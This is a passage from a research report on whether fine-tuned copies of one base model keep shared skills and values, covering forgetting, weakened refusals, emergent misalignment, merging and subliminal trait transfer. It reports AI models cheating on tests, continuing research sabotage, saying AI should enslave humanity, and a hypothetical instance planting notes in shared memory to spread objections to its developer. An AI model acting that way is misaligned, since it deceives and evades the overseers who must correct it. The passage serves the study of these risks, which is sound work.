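RL is therefore one of several ways to keep a copy's behaviour near its base, along with small training steps and examples close to what the base would have written. Copies that differ in these ways will probably forget different amounts. If the company trains its legal copy hard on lawyers' prose and its coding copy gently by RL, the legal copy is likely to lose more of what the two once shared.

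### Do two tasks depend on the same components?

A copy is more likely to lose an old skill if fine-tuning it for a new task changes components that the old skill depends on. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B to judge the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, or translate English into French.

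To find the components that mattered for a task, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. The researchers ran the model on a normal input x and on a corrupted version x′ with the crucial words masked, and estimated the importance of the edge from u to v as

S(u→v) = |average of ∇L · [a_v(x) − a_v(x′)]|.

The bracket is the change in the signal reaching v when u receives the corrupted input, and ∇L measures how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to that signal. The components joined by the 400 highest-scoring edges counted as the task's important components. Keeping only those edges preserved at least 90 per cent of performance in the settings tested.

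The layers that fine-tuning changed most were often not the ones with the most important components, so the size of an internal change does not by itself show whether a skill has been damaged. When two tasks were dissimilar, greater overlap in their important components went with a larger drop in performance on the task the model had not trained on.

Overlap between the components two tasks use can help or harm performance. Training Llama-3.2-1B on one question-answering dataset nearly tripled its score on another, with an overlap of 31 per cent. Training it on film-review sentiment cut its score on a translation test by 99 per cent, with a similar overlap of 34 per cent. Shared components seem to help when both tasks use them in the same way and to cause damage when the tasks use them differently.

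Li and colleagues then froze the components that two dissimilar tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tested, using only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the model did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains ranged from 2.05 per cent, for sentiment after training on translation, to 84.34 per cent, for translation after training on question answering. These percentages are relative to the score that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged, so they do not measure how much of the loss was recovered. The comparison was with training every weight, and freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components might also have helped somewhat.

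A developer also has to know before training begins which parts of the model to freeze. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that the parts that seem important for an unfamiliar task before training can differ sharply from those that matter afterwards. Freezing the wrong parts can stop the copy from learning the task. Chen and colleagues suggest a brief trial run on 1 per cent of the data to predict which parts the task will use.

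### What can a developer protect?

Replay protects the copy's behaviour on old material by mixing that material into the new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that a developer without the original data can have the base generate a substitute. They minimised

L_total = L_new + λL_replay,

where L_replay penalises the copy for giving different probabilities from the base on the generated text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, this almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge and science. It also allowed fast training at high learning rates.

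Replay can't help much if the copy has no room for new knowledge. After Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, it could improve its Spanish only by losing English. Text sampled from the base model may also contain no examples of rare abilities, in which case replaying it would do little to protect them.

Penalties on important weights hold the copy in place where movement would do the most harm. The classic form adds

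½ Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ,old)²

to the loss, where Fₖ estimates how strongly weight k affects the old behaviour. It needs no old examples during the new training. Luo and colleagues used a cheaper version that protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It raised final accuracy on their five tasks from 55.9 to 67.3 per cent, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights reached only 56.2 per cent.

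The same method raised the model's average on 11 other tests from 59.5 per cent before this training to 64.3 per cent after it. But the score on one of them, a set of questions about photographs of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent. When training began, there was no earlier task for the penalty to protect.

LoRA keeps the base model's weights frozen, so removing the adapter restores every original ability exactly. But the copy can still forget while the adapter is attached. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn and measured average forgetting of 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA. The LoRA models also learned less, finishing with an average accuracy of 59.5 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for full fine-tuning.

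Other results are less favourable to LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about as much forgetting with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and in one of Marek and colleagues' experiments LoRA learned less and forgot more. Researchers still disagree about how much adapters can learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites one study in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and another in which it learned as much. Developers can also combine LoRA with other protections, such as the penalty on changes to an adapter's most sensitive weights proposed in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025).

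### How much do two siblings still have in common?

Two siblings can each keep most of the base's abilities and still lose different ones. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares they keep, and m the share that both have lost. The share that both still have is

c = r₁ + r₂ − 1 + m.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each keeps 90 per cent. If their losses are independent, both lose the same 1 per cent by chance, and both keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Each copy has lost 10 per cent of its abilities, but their common ground has shrunk by 19 per cent. It shrinks further as the family grows:

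| Siblings, each keeping 90% (invented figures) | Kept by all if no two lose the same thing | Kept by all if losses are independent | Kept by all if losses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

Average test scores cannot show which column a real family is closest to. Harmon and colleagues instead counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They also corrected for lucky guesses. On questions with k options, guessing alone produces apparent forgetting of

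[(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy. A model that scores 70 per cent on four-option questions both times would seem to forget 3 per cent of them for this reason.

Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. After instruction tuning and reasoning training, losses were often greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. If different kinds of training damage knowledge of the same subjects, siblings' losses will overlap more than they would if they were independent.

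Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, offer closer evidence, because they studied actual siblings. They fine-tuned separate copies of the OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting some 140,000 passages from the base's training data. They then approximated the damage that task i did to passage j as

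zᵢⱼ ≈ αᵢβⱼ,

where αᵢ is how damaging the task is overall and βⱼ is how fragile the passage is. This simple formula accounted for more than half of the variation. To that extent, the same passages suffered whatever the copy was learning. It does not follow that half of any two siblings' losses coincide, since part of the fit comes from some tasks doing more damage than others.

The remaining variation depended on the particular task and was larger in newer, more capable models. With three such terms added together, the formula explained over 88 per cent of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65 per cent in OLMo 2. Jin and Ren also couldn't predict forgetting from subject matter. The similarity between a task and a passage had almost no correlation with forgetting, so a company can't assume that its coding copy will forget poetry and keep mathematics.

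Protecting copies against forgetting in the same way can make them more alike. If the company uses replay text from the same base for all three copies, it preserves their behaviour on the same material, so what they keep should overlap heavily.

Two copies with opposite specialisations could have fewer recallable facts in common than chance would predict. Palit and colleagues split the answers in their experiment at random between A and B. Training on answers from B's half hid the facts about A and largely spared those about B. Because the split was random, a sibling trained on answers from A's half should lose access to the facts about B instead. When recall was lowest, each copy might remember about half of the old facts, with almost none remembered by both. Most of those facts would still be stored in both copies, so brief retraining could restore much of what they had in common.

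Siblings that forget different things have less in common than those that forget the same things, but they can retain more of the base's abilities between them. The share kept by at least one of two siblings is 1 − m, where m is the share both have lost. In the invented example, this is 99 per cent if losses are independent and only 90 per cent if they are identical. If the siblings can exchange text, each can supply some of what the other has lost.

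## Do the copies keep the same values?

Two copies that have forgotten different things can fill in each other's gaps if they are willing to. That depends on their values, which most of the threat models described earlier assume still match. Hubinger expected fine-tuning for a task to leave a model's alignment unchanged. Researchers later found many cases in which it didn't, including some in which harmless training data left two copies with substantially different values.

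### What counts as a value in an experiment?

Researchers infer a model's values from what it writes and does. One method is to ask many questions that call for a judgement and check whether the answers lean the same way. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked 550 such questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. A model's value on topic T is the average of these probabilities:

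v(T) = (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose).

Another way to measure a model's values is to send it harmful requests and count how many it complies with. Researchers also give models moral questionnaires designed for people, which record the principles a model states but not whether it acts on them.

To test behaviour under pressure, researchers put a model in a situation where it would gain by breaking a rule. In a 2026 update, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it had asked Gemini models to speed up a program and counted how often they cheated instead. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the team recorded how often a model seemed aware that it was being tested. Two models may get the same score without sharing the same values, if one always behaves well and the other does so only when it suspects a test.

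### How can a family's values change?

Specialisation can leave the copies' values unchanged, shift them all in the same direction, or shift them in different directions. Only the last reduces agreement among the copies. If they all shift in the same direction, the copies agree as much as before, but their values no longer match what their developer intended.

A little arithmetic separates the two kinds of shift. Let dᵢ be the change in copy i's score on some test of values, and d̄ the average change across the family. Then

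mean of dᵢ² = d̄² + mean of (dᵢ − d̄)².

The first term on the right is the shift the copies have in common, and the second is their movement apart.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report results in *Helpfulness Hurts* that we can use to try this. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of coding, with the same settings. On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the starting model scored 60.2 per cent, the coding copy 65.2 and the helpfulness copy 35.7. The changes are +5.0 and −24.5 points, so the mean change, d̄, is −9.75. Of the mean squared change of 312.6, the common shift accounts for 95.1 and movement apart for 217.6, or about 70 per cent.

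Reinforcement learning made both copies less compassionate, the helpfulness copy much more so than the coding copy. On 114 questions in many languages, the coding copy scored 30.3 per cent and the helpfulness copy 15.4 per cent. The starting model had scored 60.2 per cent on the English questions and 38.6 per cent on the rest. But the two runs used different reward models (the systems that score answers during training), so the subject matter may not explain the whole gap between the copies.

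A recently added value may also be easier to change than one more firmly established during pretraining. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the first pair of copies differed by 25.5 points in English, but the gap disappeared when Seawell and colleagues added questions in Malay and Hindi.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken refusals?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that customers could damage a model's safety training without meaning to. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds not in the examples. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though by less.

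The effect persists in newer models but depends heavily on the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 copies of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. In 84 copies, the share of harmful requests the copy complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, the study's threshold for weakened refusal.

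Most of the damage came from collections of varied instructions and answers. One such collection, Alpaca, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA copies of the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. A similar collection about code weakened refusal in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B.

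Copies of one model can therefore differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests, even after training that seems harmless. The LoRA copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on instruction collections complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests, while those trained on mathematics or medicine complied with 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Even copies trained identically except for the random seed differed in compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

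Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on mathematics data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same school problems substantially reduced safety in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues saw almost no change. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the different results.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the copies had stopped recognising harm or had only stopped acting on it. For each original model, they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that scores a request's harmfulness from the model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to that model's copies. Using activity measured at the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of the harmful ones.

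The change appeared at the last token before the answer, where the probe's separation fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in copies with weakened refusal and 87 per cent in the others. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Still, these copies appear to classify the same requests as harmful but respond to them differently.

### Which stage of training sets the values?

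Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned copies of pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, and tracked the models' values during training. For one Llama model, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

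WildChat and Alpaca are both meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but the copies also picked up the datasets' most common stances on immigration early in training. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers labelled better and worse. Training on two standard datasets hardly changed the models' stances, because the two answers in a pair usually took much the same position and differed in style.

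When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of responses that took opposing stances on the topic, the effect depended on the training algorithm. PPO, a common method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, left the models' stances almost unchanged. DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured, but only partly reversed the model's stance when the training favoured the opposite one.

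Gemini shows a similar pattern. Google DeepMind gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later training stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

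The point at which the company's three copies separate may therefore matter a great deal. If all three go through the same supervised fine-tuning and then learn their jobs by reinforcement learning, they may keep more values in common than if each learns from its own collection of answers. This is only a tendency, since reinforcement learning reduced compassion in both of Seawell and colleagues' copies.

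### What is emergent misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. They removed comments from the code and filtered out explicit mentions of security.

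The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Its response to a request for philosophical thoughts was that AI should enslave humanity.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its account of the experiments that secure code did not have this effect. The effect was also absent when the user had asked for the same insecure code for a stated reason, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result.

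In the *Peer Review File*, the paper's referees disagreed about the explanation. One suggested that training strengthens whatever motive would have led a model to give such an answer. Another thought the classroom setting might provide a harmless cue that outweighs everything else.

Emergent misalignment also differs from weakened refusal. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with "jailbroken" ones, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models behaved very differently, giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

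The size of the effect varies a great deal by model. One referee observed that on a further set of questions, written down before the experiment, every model except GPT-4o had rates of around 3 per cent or less. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates, and cited later work by Chua and colleagues (2025):

| Training data | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B |
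|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 48% | No figure given |
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |

A developer is unlikely to train a copy entirely on bad examples by accident. In another follow-up that the researchers cite, insecure code caused broad misalignment only when at least 75 per cent of the training examples were bad, but 25 per cent was enough for bad medical advice. A small amount of later training on good examples, even on another subject, greatly reduced the misalignment.

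Betley and colleagues also decline to say that their models have misaligned goals. The bad answers vary widely and don't seem to serve any purpose, and the models behaved much the same whether the prompt said they would gain or lose points. Such copies could do harm in many conversations, but that harm would not be evidence that they share a goal they would wait to pursue.

### Do misaligned siblings go wrong in the same way?

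Copies fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data would still agree with one another if the data all changed them in the same way. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a shared change inside the models. They averaged a misaligned model's internal activity over two sets of answers and took the difference between the averages as its "misalignment direction". Adding this direction to a model's activity can cause misaligned behaviour, and removing it can reduce it. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

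*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement depends on the format of the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical examples as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

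They then tried to repair the Olmo copy trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction cut this rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. A fix derived from one copy could therefore make another worse.

The copies also misbehaved most on questions close to their own training data. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise finds that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

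A copy trained on flawed code and a copy trained on flawed legal work might fail on different questions and because of different internal changes. Three copies trained on bad advice in ordinary conversation would probably have more in common.

Tests of behaviour also find variety. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. If r is how often a model misbehaves in one of these ways, they measured the change as

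Δ = (r_after − r_before)/(1 − r_before),

so a rise from 10 to 55 per cent gives Δ = 0.5. They also gave every copy the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Among 1,317 pairs of copies with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Many of these pairs came from different base models, so the figure is not a measure of how much siblings differ, but it does show how much a single score can hide.

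Stated principles can also shift. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models tended to move towards the opposite pole on a moral questionnaire, for example from care towards harm. Models trained on trivia did so consistently, but models trained on code showed mixed results.

Fine-tuning may change the behaviour of the newest models less. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average change across all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Most of Gemma's change was in deception. The Qwen result may be partly due to the model's unusual architecture, since the LoRA adapters changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

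### What does merging do to values?

Merging can spread a change in values as well as a skill. In *Model merging and safety alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise, and they proposed adding safety data to the merging process. One misaligned specialist could therefore affect every copy of the final model in a merge like Cohere's. The copies would share the same values because they would be identical, but those values might differ from their developer's.

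Developers can also use merging to restore a value. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while improving performance at the new task. Merging can do harm if the earlier model had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions, and the merged models' scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the pretrained level.

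A developer may be able to add or remove a single value. *Geometry of Values* (2026) trained small language models on moral dilemmas that set one value against another. Adding or subtracting the resulting task vector reversed the model's priorities, and in most cases a 3-billion-weight model kept at least 96 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. If this works in larger models, a company could use it to give its copies the same priorities again, or to give each customer's copy different ones.

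These results don't settle how much of one specialist's emergent misalignment survives when a developer merges that specialist with several healthy siblings. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) addresses this question and notes that merging has received much less attention than steering a model's internal activity, although developers merge models more often than they steer them.

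### Can identical copies come to want different things?

Copies can also diverge without any change to their weights. Each instance reads its own prompt, conversation and notes, which can affect what it says and does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where a model's choice of tool implied a belief, the choices shifted in line with the stated beliefs.

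Agents that run for a long time provide more striking examples, but these are only anecdotes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one agent devoted nearly all its activity to spreading the hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. A person who ran several agents there found that a new instance of Claude Opus 4.6 objected to a deceptive plan, while a long-running instance called it brilliant, even though nothing in that instance's earlier context was objectionable. In another case, an instance devised a way to exploit a prediction market's software, then refused to carry out its own plan after the system condensed its context.

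If context has this much influence, a population of identical copies could contain many different sets of aims. Some would support a rebellion and others would oppose it, as people do. An account such as *AI 2027*, in which all instances of Agent-4 act as one, would then need to explain how they agreed despite their separate histories.

The main objection is that context changes what the model thinks its user wants, not what the model values. An agent surrounded by posts about the hadith will write about the hadith because that seems to be its job. On this view, the instances share one set of values, including helpfulness, and apply it in different circumstances. One user put Opus in a long conversation full of racist claims and asked for instructions that would lead a future AI to exterminate particular groups. Opus refused, although complying would have been the natural continuation.

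That refusal is good evidence that some trained values withstand a hostile context, but not that all of them do. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having it continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. The model actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Helpfulness alone doesn't explain this well, unless the model took the earlier sabotage as a sign of what its user wanted.

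The tool-choice experiments don't distinguish between the two views either, because a model following its user would also choose the tool the user seemed to prefer. A better test would give an instance a long history that favours some cause, then a new user who clearly wants something incompatible with it. If the instance drops the cause, it was probably following its user, but if it keeps working for the cause against the new user's wishes, its history has given it an aim of its own.

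The difference matters more in a crisis than in everyday work. Two instances that faithfully serve rival users will oppose each other whichever view is right. But if they share underlying values, they might still act alike when deciding whether to resist human control. If their histories have changed what they want, their shared weights are a much weaker reason to expect this.

Shared memory can also make instances' values more alike. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that, in a few contexts, comes to object to how its developer treats AI systems. One instance leaves a note in a shared memory bank to persuade later instances. Values that include a wish for long-term influence may be especially likely to spread this way, because they give an instance a reason to pass them on. The copies' values could grow more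 alike while moving further from what their developer intended, even if every test before release had found the copies well aligned.

Redwood Research calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear example. It suggests precautions such as keeping several independent memory banks, periodically deleting memories, and using a monitor instance that can't access them. Separate memories would make it harder for one bad idea to reach every copy, but would also give the copies more opportunity to develop different aims.

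## Can a trait pass from one copy to another through training data?

Training data can pass a trait from one model to another even when no reader would find the trait in the data. A note in a shared memory can also spread a value among copies, but a person can read the note. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the training-data effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Developers often train one model on text written by another, so a trait could spread through a family of copies without anyone intending it.

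### The owl experiment

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

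Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of answers naming owls rose from 1.1 to 30.7 per cent on average, but results varied widely between runs. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent. More harmful traits can pass in the same way, but not in every model. When a prompt made the teacher malicious, training on its numbers raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 29.5 per cent in Qwen but to only 0.6 per cent in Llama.

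Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the trait in the data. They asked other language models to judge the numbers and also put examples in a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen.

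The trait mostly failed to pass when the teacher and student were different models. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma each write 40,000 number lists. For each pairing of teacher and student, they trained the student on the 10,000 lists that it scored as fitting the owl prompt best. Students named owls in 6.8 to 29.3 per cent of answers when the lists came from their own model, and in 0.8 to 2.1 per cent when the lists came from another.

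The numbers contain a signal because the owl prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. For an answer r, let

G(r) = log P(r | owl prompt) − log P(r | neutral prompt).

The average of G over the teacher's answers is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes those probabilities. For a single list, G can be positive or negative. Liu and colleagues found that an example's G correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, G's correlation with the accumulated change was 0.77 to 0.85.

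### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the student would change in the same way as the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀ and the teacher has since moved by Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs used for training change with the weights. For a small Δ_T, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, and one small gradient step towards them changes the student's weights by

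δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the step size. The product of this step with the teacher's change is

δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖²,

which cannot be negative. So whatever prompts the training uses, the student's first step never points away from the teacher's own change. It points partly along that change if the teacher's outputs on those prompts reveal any of it.

The result requires that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the training steps be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It does not establish how much of the trait the student will acquire, or that later steps will keep moving the student in the teacher's direction. It also gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one, so models with different starting weights might still pass traits to each other for some other reason.

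A model with two weights shows why transfer can be partial. One weight, x, is the strength of a preference for owls, the other, y, is something unrelated, and the numbers the model writes depend only on x + y. The teacher has moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0). A student that starts at (0, 0) and is trained to match the teacher's numbers changes both weights equally and stops at (½, ½), where x + y is also 1. It has acquired half of the teacher's preference and an unrelated change.

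The effect appears in small image classifiers, where researchers can follow the mathematics. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student learns only to copy some of the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many training steps in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Part of each update still favours the teacher's task, but drift in the weights and the teacher's other training examples add terms that may not.

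Zhang and Chen found two limits on transfer in similar networks. The student's performance first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from their common starting point. Transfer also depended on which of the teacher's outputs the student copied. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' answers about digits. Students with a narrow classical network acquired 41 per cent of the confusion, while those with a standard image-recognition design acquired almost none. So even copies with the same starting point may not pass on a trait if the teacher's outputs barely depend on the weights that changed.

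### Does the student learn a single direction?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a simpler description of what passes between large models. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated one for the teacher as

v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)],

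where h is the internal activity and x is a request for numbers. They also calculated v_student, the average change that fine-tuning made to the student's activity. During training, the student's change came to point in much the same direction as v_teacher.

Blank and colleagues then tested whether these directions caused the effect. When they removed v_teacher from a teacher that still had its trait prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they added v_teacher to a model with no trait prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. In the trained students, resetting the component along v_student to its original value removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Adding v_student to an untrained model produced some of that behaviour.

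This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired preferences for the ones that steering could make the model favour (a correlation of 0.75), and preferences for the four animals on which steering had no effect did not transfer. The account also offers a reason why traits fail to transfer between different models. Adding a trait's direction helped a model predict numbers that the same model had written under that trait, but adding OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

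Hadley and Gultepe dispute that this happens with prompted teachers. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared teachers given a trait prompt with teachers given a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers closely reproduced the vector at the same layer. Students of the prompted teachers did not, even when their preferences changed as much or more. The two studies used different models and measurements, so a single direction may explain most of the transfer in some models and little in others.

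Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. This made the preference changes 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The result suggests that the trait passes through arbitrary quirks of the weights, and copies of one base model share many such quirks. Noise should have weakened the effect if the trait were carried by meaningful associations between owls and particular numbers.

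### Do the teacher and student need the same base?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of a common origin matter for transfer. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They fine-tuned each teacher to have a favourite animal, so a teacher and student from the same model were related much as a fine-tuned copy is to its base. They counted a transfer when a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

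| What the teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

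Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, and it also occurred between OLMo models pretrained on different collections of text. So none of these similarities is necessary for transfer, and the earlier failures between unlike models probably reflect weak transfer more than a complete barrier. A common origin still makes a large difference when the student learns from written numbers. Sharing the whole model gave by far the strongest transfer. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights.

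The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they became worse at predicting text in general. Most of the detailed tests used a model with only 160 million weights, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

Sharing a base model was no longer an advantage when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written text. DeepSeek uses this method with its specialists. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the different model taught the preference more effectively than a copy of the student's own base did.

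Part of the reason is that this method conveys more than the visible text. Even if no animal appears in the text, the training signal includes the teacher's slightly higher probability for "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed 43 spellings of animal names from that signal, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. Almost none remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one. Transfer through the rest of the signal therefore still seems to depend on how similar the two models are.

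Some models are better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. The smallest Pythia passed its preference to larger models but acquired little from them. Versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining also differed in both abilities. Transfer from the coding copy to the legal copy therefore doesn't imply equal transfer in the other direction.

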